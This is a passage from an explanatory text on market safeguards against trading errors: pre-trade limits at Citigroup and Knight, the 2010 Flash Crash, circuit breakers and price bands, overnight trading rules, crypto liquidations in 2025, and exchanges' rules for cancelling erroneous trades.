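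One warning did concern the value of the whole basket, which was over the soft limit of $100 million. But the warning gave no figure because price data was missing, and the PRA reports that it was at the bottom of the list.

The automatic controls stopped most of the basket.

| Stage | Orders left | Value left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks on each order's value and number of shares | 291 | $196 billion |
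| After rejections for missing data and closed markets | 284 | $189 billion |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard block on value let through any single order below $2 billion, about 34 times what the trader meant to sell in the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had not installed it in London. That limit was almost 70 times the intended basket but less than 1% of the one the trader created, so it would rarely have interfered with a trader's work and would have stopped this error completely.

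A pre-set limit can easily stop an error that arrives all at once and is thousands of times too large. Knight's error was harder to stop with a firm-wide limit, because millions of small faulty trades had to be distinguished from the firm's normal business.

Clicking past a soft warning was a form of approval, and Citigroup already had reasons to doubt this check. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. That November a trader on the same desk closed the same warning window, which led to a minor loss, and explained that traders saw it frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The person who clicked past the warnings in 2022 had also made the error, and so still believed that the basket was worth $58 million. RTS 6 is stricter about orders that a firm's pre-trade controls have blocked, because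 the risk management function must verify them and a designated person must authorise them.

Another limit was out of date. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The algorithm suspended eight of the orders and would have suspended more at 5%.

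Traders in a different part of the firm changed the maximum size of their electronic quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of those changes were increases, so the practical effect may have been small, but a limit that traders can change by themselves is closer to a soft warning than to a hard block.

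The loss was limited because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. At 09:07 the trader saw a large negative position on a risk screen where there should have been a positive one, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received.

Nobody responsible for monitoring had noticed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. Its staff rang other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later.

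Citigroup lost $48 million. A European share index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The trader took about 14 minutes to notice the sales and stop them, which saved Citigroup from a much larger loss but was too late to protect other investors.

Within 11 days, Citigroup added the hard block on baskets in London, lowered the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and restored the price threshold to 5%. In May 2024, the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

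### Enforcement and new rules

The Knight case was the SEC's first under the market access rule. The firm paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. At the time, brokers had little official guidance beyond the text of the rule, and lawyers such as WilmerHale's studied the Knight order to see what the SEC expected. In April 2014 the SEC's staff published answers to 19 common questions. The National Law Review reported that a broker can hand over some regulatory checks to a client only if that client is also a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

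FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, published guidance on supervising algorithms in 2015. In 2016 the SEC approved a FINRA rule requiring people who design or substantially modify trading algorithms to register. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* also describes regular testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

In Britain, the fine on Citigroup was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised it. In a note on the FCA's 2025 review of firms' controls, the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explained that the RTS 6 duties still apply in Britain, including the yearly self-assessment, the stress tests and the kill switch. The FCA has also proposed moving the rules for trading venues from a regulation inherited from the EU into its own handbook, according to A&O Shearman's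 *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. That would let the FCA change them more easily.

Fines are probably not why firms set limits. Knight's penalty was less than 3% of what it had already lost, and its parent company merged with a competitor within a year. The firm had a strong reason to avoid such a loss and still left a $2 million limit unconnected. Knight and Citigroup each had the right kind of automatic limit in another part of the business. A regulator or a firm's own auditors can find such gaps by comparing desks, which takes less work than trying to imagine every possible fault.

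## Market-wide pauses and price bands

A firm that stops its own trading programs, as Knight and Citigroup eventually did, protects itself but not the market. If other traders relied on its offers, prices may move further when it stops, and if many firms stop at once, there may be nobody to trade with. An exchange can avoid this by pausing trading for buyers and sellers together.

A circuit breaker halts all trading when prices move by a set amount, while a price band lets trading continue but only within a set range. The United States rebuilt its rules after a crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

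### The Flash Crash

The official account of the 2010 Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares respectively. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reprints its executive summary. Much of the account concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

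By 2:30 p.m., worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones share index down by about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a fund manager, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a further fall.

The manager had sold as many contracts in one day before, using a mix of manual trading and several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts had then taken more than five hours to sell. This time it used one program, which was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes.

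Volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts among themselves and doubled the volume to 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000, even though no new investors had arrived. Something like this happened. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts but rarely held more than three or four thousand, so they soon began to sell as well, and the program sold faster as the volume rose.

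Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, worth almost $1.5 billion at roughly $55,000 each, but added only about 200 contracts, or about $11 million, to their holdings. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and offers to buy dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 the CME's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, using a safeguard the exchange calls stop logic. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which turn into sales when the price falls to a certain level, so one fall can set off sales that cause another. According to the IFM (2011), a futures-industry education body, stop logic aims to prevent such a chain, and a widening gap between buyers' and sellers' prices triggered it that day. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise.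 The fund manager's program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

### When every firm pauses alone

Share prices did not recover as quickly. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. The systems paused as designed, and staff considered whether the prices were errors, how much risk their firm was carrying, and whether the exchanges would cancel some of the trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

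Some firms cut the number of shares they offered to trade or quoted worse prices, and many withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so their traders could follow only some of the shares.

Suppose ten firms are each willing to buy 1,000 shares, and frightened investors want to sell 6,000. Together the firms can buy them all. But if five firms pause, the other five can buy only 5,000, and no one is left to buy the last 1,000 at a reasonable price. A market-wide halt would have stopped the sellers too.

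On 6 May the last sellers traded against "stub quotes", which market makers posted at absurd prices only because the rules required them always to quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, that were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

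The bad trades were a small part of the market, since more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their earlier price. But many came from small investors' orders, including stop-loss orders meant to limit their losses.

### Who caused it, and what the five seconds did

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected to the focus on one manager's sales. It pointed out that the manager's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the manager accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. The manager sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

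These figures are compatible with the staff's. Up to 2:45 the manager sold about 35,000 contracts, or about 44% of the roughly 80,000 net contracts sold by everyone who was reducing their holdings. The CME also counted every resale, which makes any original seller's share look small. If an investor sells one contract and fast traders then resell it ten times, the investor made only one of the 11 sales but caused all the selling pressure.

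In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with large orders that one does not intend to fill. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but the plea did not settle whether he had caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-Mini market to the millisecond. They found the imbalance that the prosecutors described, but it was so far from the current price that it had almost no relation to later price changes. They concluded that the large sale, on a day when traders were already nervous, was enough to explain the crash.

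Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the fastest E-Mini traders, who might have stopped the fall. They compared these traders' behaviour with the three previous days and found that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell. This is consistent with programs running as usual in conditions their designers hadn't planned for.

Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrage traders buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, so buying in one market normally supports prices in another. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports from the same research that the shares whose prices diverged first between venues also crashed first.

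The five-second pause gets much of the credit for the recovery. In their 2010 slides, the SEC and CFTC date the rebound from the pause, and the CME says it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing fits, but the evidence comes from a single event. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that follows the same index, arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices started to recover straight afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The pause may have been necessary for this but not sufficient.

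However much the pause helped, it gave people no more time to approve trades than Taiwan's five-second auctions did. It probably helped by letting programs recalculate with updated prices and letting offers to buy accumulate. The firms' own pauses gave people much more time to think, but removed offers that the market needed.

### How price bands work

In June 2010 the SEC introduced a circuit breaker for individual shares, starting with those in the S&P 500. If a price moved 10% within five minutes, every American venue had to stop trading the share for five minutes. But the pause could begin only after someone had traded at the bad price. The exchanges therefore designed a scheme of price bands, known as limit up-limit down, to block such trades. The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

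The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the group of exchanges that runs the scheme, explains how the price bands are calculated. The reference price is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. Software adds and subtracts a percentage, which depends on the share, to get the upper and lower bands, and venues must have procedures to prevent trades outside them. Once a reference price has been in place for at least 30 seconds, the software updates it if the new one would differ by 1% or more.

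| Previous closing price | Large companies and heavily traded funds | Other shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

The bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is often heavy.

Suppose a large company's reference price is $25. A five per cent band lets the share trade between $23.75 and $26.25. A large sale then uses up all the offers to buy within the band. The lowest asking price is $23.75, the bottom of the band, and the highest bid is $23.50. The share enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If a buyer accepts $23.75 or the seller withdraws, ordinary trading resumes. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

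Fifteen seconds is long enough for programs to react, and perhaps for a trader already watching that share. A mistaken order will often disappear in that time. The five-minute pause is for cases where the price may have moved for a good reason and people need time to find out why.

Because the bands follow the price, they stop sudden moves but not steady ones. If the $25 share falls smoothly by 4% every five minutes, the five-minute average stays about 2% above the latest price, and the 1% update rule adds at most about another 1%, so the price never reaches the 5% band. After an hour the share has lost 39% without a pause. That may be desirable if the company has announced terrible news, but a faulty program that sold steadily for an hour wouldn't trigger a pause either.

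### How often the bands stop trading

In 2025 American shares entered 97,195 limit states, or about 389 a day, and 10,763 of these (11%) led to a pause. Limit states were up 29% on 2024 and pauses were up 22%. In about nine cases out of ten, normal trading resumed within 15 seconds, without a pause.

Pauses are rare for large companies. The roughly 1,000 in the 5% group had about 0.4 pauses a day between them, or about one per company every ten years. The 4,400 smaller companies with shares above $3 had about 31 a day, or one per company every seven months or so. The committee, whose members run the exchanges, concluded that the bands needed no recalibration. Counts of pauses can't show how many were useful, but pauses are clearly frequent enough that the scheme can be judged without waiting for a rare emergency.

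On 24 August 2015, trading pauses that were each reasonable on their own combined to make the disruption worse. American shares dropped sharply at the opening after steep falls in China, and the exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, mostly funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and market makers keep its price close to the basket's value by trading one against the other. When several of the shares are paused, nobody knows exactly what the basket is worth, and a market maker who buys the fund cannot sell all the shares to cover the risk. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

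The bands also depend on correct data. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes bands for shares listed in New York led to pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's A shares, which had been trading above $620,000, appeared to have fallen 99.97%, to $185.10. The New York exchange later cancelled the erroneous trades, which correct bands are meant to prevent. A safeguard also failed at Citigroup, where a bug had switched off an order check, but in the New York case every firm relied on the same faulty figures.

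### Halting the whole market

A market-wide crash can leave most individual shares within their bands, so the United States also halts trading across the market when the S&P 500 falls far enough. No market-wide halt occurred on 6 May 2010, when the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow. The present thresholds date from 2013.

The fall counts from the previous day's close, a fixed point, so a slow decline counts as much as a sudden one.

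| Fall in the S&P 500 | If it closed at 6,000 | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 5,580 | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

A fall of 7% or 13% at or after 3:25 p.m. does not halt trading, which ends at 4:00. Each of these two thresholds can trigger a halt only once a day.

The 7% rule first halted the market in March 2020, when the pandemic reached America, and did so four times in eight trading days.

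| Date | Halt began | Fall at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices closed lower than when the halt began. That doesn't mean the halts failed, because they were meant to let investors adjust without the confusion of 2010, and investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. A 2021 review by exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. However, the reviewers ran the mechanism or traded under it themselves, and they had no comparable days without halts.

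### Do halts cause the falls they are meant to stop?

Critics argue that the prospect of a halt can push prices towards the level that triggers it, because investors rush to sell for fear of being locked in. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose a fund must raise cash today and the market will close for the day if the index falls one more percentage point. Selling in a hurry would get the fund a price 1% worse. If the market closes first, the fund must borrow at a cost of 3%. It should sell at once if the chance of closure is more than one in three. But its sale pushes the index down, which raises the chance of closure for the next fund. If the market would close for only 15 minutes and the delay cost the fund 0.2%, it would do better to wait even if the halt were certain.

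Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing build a more general model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, the prospect of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile, so the rule makes the market more likely to reach the trigger.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% soon after lunch and reached 7% a few minutes after trading resumed. The index hit both limits again on 7 January, and the market closed for the day before 10 a.m., after about 15 minutes of trading. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

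The second fall was fast on both days, as the magnet effect would predict. But investors had other reasons to sell. The Chinese currency was weakening, a survey of factories had poor results, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. Shares also fell heavily later in the month, when no circuit breaker was in force. The case against this design is stronger than the case against halts in general, because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart. Investors who had just had 15 minutes to worry could see that a further fall of ordinary size would close the market until the next day.

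The American halts of March 2020 show little sign of a magnet effect. The first three came within about five minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so investors had hardly any time to rush towards the trigger. Trading after the halts is a better test, because investors then knew that another halt would come at 13%. The index did not fall that far on any of the four days, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. But a halt at 13% lasts only 15 minutes, while a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The market has never come close to the 20% threshold under the present rule, so nobody knows how investors would behave near it.

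### Rules for trading at night

American exchanges have been preparing to trade for 23 hours a day, five days a week. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca planned to add a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on Sunday 6 December 2026. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026), published that week, still gave that as the expected start date. NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq's Near Round-The-Clock Trading Starts Dec. 6* (2026) adds that the systems that combine prices from all exchanges will run overnight for the first time.

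The limit up-limit down scheme did not cover overnight trading, so the exchanges proposed temporary rules, which the SEC approved on 5 August in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The price bands stay fixed all night. The lower band is 20% below the official closing price or the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $50 and its last such trade is at $55, it can trade overnight between $40 and $66.

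The bands must also be at least $3 from the reference price for shares that close at $1 or more, and at least $1 for cheaper ones. A $10 share can therefore trade between $7 and $13. A $2 share has an upper band of $5 and a lower band below zero, so the bands don't protect it against a fall. During the day, its bands would be $1.60 and $2.40.

A share that reaches its band at night does not pause automatically, because a daytime pause ends with an auction and the exchanges expected too few buyers and sellers at night for an auction to produce a reliable price (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). The exchange that lists the share may still halt trading if, for example, orders keep arriving outside the band. The halt then lasts until the night session ends.

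That seems reasonable, but it leaves the response to unusual news to somebody's judgment in the middle of the night. Suppose news at 10 p.m. cuts the value of the $50 share, which hadn't moved by 7:45, to about $30. Its lower band is $40. Informed investors will sell to anyone still offering $40 or more, and trading will then largely stop because no one else will pay that much. During the day, the share would pause within seconds and reopen nearer its new value. At night, careless buyers can go on overpaying by about $10 until the exchange acts or the session ends. Sessions end at 4 a.m. partly because companies often publish news early in the morning, and the exchanges did not want prices to be tied to the previous day's at that time.

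Based on trading on Blue Ocean, an existing overnight venue, the exchanges estimate that the bands would affect about one share or fund a night and less than 0.1% of volume. Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20% from the last price, so the exchanges counted trades near an 18% limit instead and acknowledged that they could not see the rejected orders. They chose 20% for the bands largely because existing venues used it. The exchanges hope to have later rules ready by the end of 2027, which would probably let the bands move with the market and might narrow them.

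Several large American banks were reluctant to take part in round-the-clock stock trading, partly because few people trade at night. *Wall Street banks prepare for round-the-clock stock trading, reluctantly* (Sen, Reuters, December 2025) reports that a Bank of America executive wanted the right risk protections in place first. Thin trading makes a pause more useful, because a single large order can move the price further, but it also leaves fewer traders to respond during the pause.

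### Crypto in October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have traded around the clock for years. Protos' *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca to start 23/5 trading next week* notes that they generally stop only for hacking attacks or a few minutes of maintenance. They have no market-wide trading halt and no regulator with authority over all of them.

Many of their customers trade with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. To avoid a loss of its own, the exchange automatically sells the position a little before that, without asking the trader. This sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down and may trigger the next customer's liquidation.

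On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth within hours, and many smaller coins fell much further. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, the most it had ever recorded, affecting about 1.6 million traders. That figure is the full size of the positions, including borrowed money. Traders who had borrowed nine dollars for every dollar of their own would have put up about $1.9 billion.

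Prices also diverged between exchanges, as they had between trading venues in 2010. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own price to value the tokens that customers had put up as security, and liquidated some customers' positions as a result. It later compensated those customers.

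A common pause might have given arbitrage traders time to bring the prices back together, and customers time to add money to their accounts. An exchange that paused alone would have prevented its customers from closing their positions while the price kept moving elsewhere. Even if the exchanges agreed on a common rule, they would have to decide which price to measure a fall from, because a market that never closes has no closing price.

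## Cancelling trades after the event

Price bands and halts have to act before a bad trade takes place. An exchange can also let the trade happen and cancel it afterwards, which gives a person half an hour or more to judge what two computers did in microseconds. Cancelling a trade the same afternoon is easier than it sounds because neither side has carried it out yet. The money and the shares change hands at settlement, which in the United States now comes one business day after the trade and in 2010 came three.

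### How an exchange cancels a trade

American exchanges call such trades "clearly erroneous". Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022) defines them as trades with an obvious error in any term, such as the price, number of shares or identity of the stock. The broker that made the mistake, for itself or a customer, must complain in writing within 30 minutes of the trade and explain why it was an error. A Nasdaq official notifies the other side and can ask both sides for evidence. The official generally rules within 30 minutes of the complaint, and at the latest before the market opens the next day. Senior officials can also cancel trades without a complaint.

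Either side can usually appeal. The exchange MIAX gives firms 30 minutes from the ruling, according to its form *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023). Nasdaq sends appeals to a review committee, and according to an SEC notice (2007) it charged $500 to a firm that appealed and lost. When a great many trades are in dispute, certainty about which trades stand matters more than the chance to appeal. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, which covers trades made away from the exchanges, nobody can appeal a ruling that FINRA makes jointly with an exchange.

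The official has less to decide than this procedure suggests, because the result depends mainly on the distance between the trade's price and a reference price. The reference price is normally that of the last sale on any exchange before the disputed trade. These are Nasdaq's thresholds:

| Stocks in the complaint | Regular hours | Before the opening or after the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than five, reference price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
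| Fewer than five, $25 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Fewer than five, above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Five to 19, within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more, within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Until the autumn of 2022 the regular-hours column applied to nearly all stocks. It now applies only to securities that have no price bands.

Suppose that, under the older arrangement, a stock last traded at $40 and a mistyped order then sold 1,000 shares at $37.60, which is 6% lower and brings the seller $2,400 less. The threshold for a $40 stock was 5%, or $38, so Nasdaq would cancel the trade if the broker complained in time. If the same mistake hit ten stocks, the threshold would be 10%, or $36, and the trades would stand. If it hit 20, Nasdaq would cancel only trades at $28 or less. A mistake in a single stock would also stand if the trade took place in the evening.

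The wide threshold for large events makes some sense, because real news may cause 50 stocks to fall together, while a one-second jump of 6% in a single stock is probably the result of a mistake. For smaller events outside the price bands, the official can also consider news, recent halts or a system failure. Nasdaq has no numerical threshold for bonds and gives the official a list of 17 factors to weigh.

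### The 60% line

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* gives the total as 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Slides from the SEC and CFTC show that 227 of those securities were exchange-traded funds.

Numerical thresholds for cancelling trades existed before the crash. The SEC (2005) had published a proposal for a "bright line" test, and The Trade, an industry magazine, reported that the exchanges had adopted common rules before the crash. But these rules left room for exceptions in large events. The New York exchange's rule had a paragraph on "Unusual Circumstances and Joint Market Rulings", which the exchange asked to replace in a June 2010 filing that the SEC published. Nobody could have looked up the 60% figure while trading on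 6 May, because the exchanges chose it after the trades were done.

Many sellers fell short of the 60% cutoff for cancellation. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) counts exchange-traded fund trades between 2:40 and 3:00 by how far the price had dropped. About 11,000 were at least 60% down, including some 9,000 that were down 90% or more. Another 4,340 were between 30% and 60% down and were not cancelled. Their sellers received about $33 million, between $20 million and $31 million less than the shares had been worth at 2:40.

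A fixed cutoff also treats nearly identical trades very differently. If a fund was trading at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold 1,000 shares at $16 got them back, while another who sold 1,000 at $16.01 was left with a loss of $23,990.

### Why buyers stayed away

The investor who gets the shares back is taking them from a buyer who may already have resold them. Suppose a market maker bought 10,000 of those shares at $15 and sold them on another exchange at $36 as the price recovered, expecting a profit of $210,000. That evening the exchanges cancelled the purchase because its price was 62.5% below the reference price, but let the sale stand because its price was only 10% below. The market maker now owed 10,000 shares that it didn't have. If it had to buy them at $39 the next morning, it lost $30,000 after buying when the market was short of buyers.

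Market makers normally earn very little per share, so even a small chance of cancellation is enough to make them stop trading. A firm that expects to make 5 cents a share if its trade stands, and to lose $2 a share if the exchange cancels it, should stop trading once the chance of cancellation is above about 2.4%. On 6 May no firm could estimate that chance, because the cut-off for cancelling trades did not exist yet. Buyers hoping to pay half price could accept a much higher chance of cancellation, but a market can't function with only those buyers.

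There is some evidence that firms reasoned this way. Less than two weeks after the crash, the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reported anecdotes about traders who had switched off their algorithms because they expected cancellations and did not know the cut-off. The final official report, whose summary Misunderstood Finance later reprinted, found that uncertainty about cancellations can affect firms' willingness to trade. Many of the firms interviewed for the report had complained about the 60% line. All of this evidence comes from the firms themselves, and they had several other reasons to withdraw that afternoon, so it can't show how many would have stayed if they had known the cut-off. The SEC accepted the complaint anyway and called the process "not sufficiently clear or transparent".

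### Thresholds fixed beforehand

On 10 September 2010 the SEC approved a trial of new rules that set the 30% threshold for events of 20 stocks or more and reduced the exchanges' freedom to depart from the published numbers. Under these rules, with the same 2:40 reference price, the 4,340 fund trades would have qualified for cancellation. In a large event, the exchanges still decide together afterwards which moment's price to use as the reference. A buyer in a crash therefore knows the percentage threshold but may have to guess the reference price.

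The trial lasted 12 years, and for most of that time it conflicted with the price bands that began in 2013. If a smaller company's shares traded at $60, the bands allowed trades between $54 and $66. Somebody could therefore buy at $57, but the trade could then be cancelled because the price was 5% below the last sale and the threshold for cancelling was 3%. Two commenters had asked for a change before the bands started, and an advisory group to the SEC recommended one in 2016.

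The exchanges made the change in 2022. Nasdaq argued in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) that the bands protect investors better than cancellation does, because they stop most bad trades from happening. A trade inside the bands now stands, with a few exceptions. In the example of the $40 stock, if the company were large, its lower band would be $38 and the sale at $37.60 could no longer happen. If the company were small, its band would reach down to $36, and the sale would happen and stand.

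The exceptions deal mostly with cases where the bands are missing or wrong. In one of Nasdaq's examples, a company merges every ten of its shares into one. The old shares closed at $5, so the new ones should be worth $50, but trading opens at $5 by mistake. The software sets bands of $4.50 to $5.50, and everyone who sells within them loses about nine-tenths of the value. Nasdaq can then set the reference price at $50 and cancel the trades. Cancellation is useful here because it brings in a person who knows about the share merger, which the software did not take into account.

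The old conflict between price bands and cancellation rules may return with overnight trading. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026), the April order approving 23-hour trading, Nasdaq said it would rely on its clearly erroneous rules in the night session too. The fixed night band would let a $60 stock trade as low as $48, but if Nasdaq uses its evening thresholds, a trade 6% from the last sale would be open to cancellation. The 30-minute deadline will also be harder to meet at 2 a.m. for a broker with few staff on duty.

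### Why most of Knight's trades stood

Knight's faulty router hit far more than 20 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that the New York exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. The exchange said it would cancel only trades at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Daily Maverick, a South African news site. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76, qualified. Harley-Davidson, which fell 12% to $37.84, and Abercrombie & Fitch, which rose 9%, did not.

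Either of those moves could have passed the 5% threshold if Knight's error had been in a single stock. The error was harder to undo because it affected many stocks. Knight's orders had dominated trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, and in most of these it had no remedy.

The rule depends on price, and price was not the main problem with Knight's trades. Its loss of about $460 million was roughly 7% of the $6.65 billion of positions it ended up with, so a typical trade was probably well inside the limit. Knight had bought and sold enormous quantities at slightly bad prices, and then had to reverse the trades. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reported that Knight's buying had pushed many prices up and that the losses seemed to come from selling the shares back for less. Knight's own stock fell 32% on the day of the fault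 and 63% the next day, a combined fall of three-quarters. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) says the firm had been on the edge of bankruptcy.

The firm came close to ruin over an obvious mistake, but cancelling all of the more than 4 million trades would have moved a large part of the loss to people who had done nothing wrong. They had accepted ordinary-looking offers, and some of them will have hedged or reinvested the money within seconds. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that clearly defined rules on which trades the exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty, according to the law firm CMS (2012).

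Leaving the trades alone also kept up the pressure on other firms to check their systems. A firm that could count on cancellation would have much less reason to connect its limits to controls that enforce them. The present rules still weaken this incentive somewhat for the most absurd errors, since those are the ones that exchanges cancel. The fees do little to discourage firms from seeking cancellation. Nasdaq charges nothing for the first two unsuccessful complaints in a month and $250 for each one after that, while a successful complaint about 10,000 shares sold $4 too cheaply is worth $40,000.

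### What makes a trade reversible

Exchanges can undo trades because they have a complete record of them. On 6 May they needed only the price, the time and the two firms involved, which every exchange records for its own trades. They finished most of the work without knowing what had caused the crash. Finding the cause took months, partly because, as the CFTC and SEC complained, officials often needed weeks or longer just to compile data on who the large traders were.

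The parties are also identifiable and bound by the exchange's rules. A broker that loses a profitable trade to a cancellation can appeal, but it can't ignore the decision and keep the shares.

Cancelling a trade requires authority over both sides of it. The United States has many exchanges, so it relies on agreement between them instead of a single central body. FINRA generally cancels an off-exchange trade if an exchange has cancelled similar ones, and lets it stand if any exchange has let similar ones stand. Without such coordination, a firm that bought in one place and sold in another could have one trade cancelled and be left with the other whenever two officials disagreed.

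Lastly, money can repair the harm. Shares in a company are interchangeable, so returning the cash and the shares puts both sides almost where they were, if this happens before they act on the trade. FINRA's rule on errors that run over several days therefore allows trades to be cancelled only until they settle. Air defence has no equivalent remedy for the crews that Patriot shot down.

A market on a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly, lacks most of this. Its record is better than a stock exchange's, since anybody can read every transaction. But the parties appear only as strings of characters, no official can order a reversal, and a payment is normally final within minutes. A company such as Binance, which keeps its own accounts of its customers' trades, is in between, as it could compensate customers in October 2025 but had no power over trades they had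 made elsewhere.

People have reversed a large blockchain transaction at least once. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and moved about a third of its money, worth more than $50 million, into an account the attacker controlled. The program's rules locked the money there for about a month. In that time Ethereum's developers wrote a change to the ledger that returned the money to the investors, and most of the people who ran the network's computers adopted it. A minority refused because they thought nobody should be able to rewrite the record, and they carried on with the old version, which has been a separate currency ever since.

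## Automatic shutdown in reactors, power grids and railways

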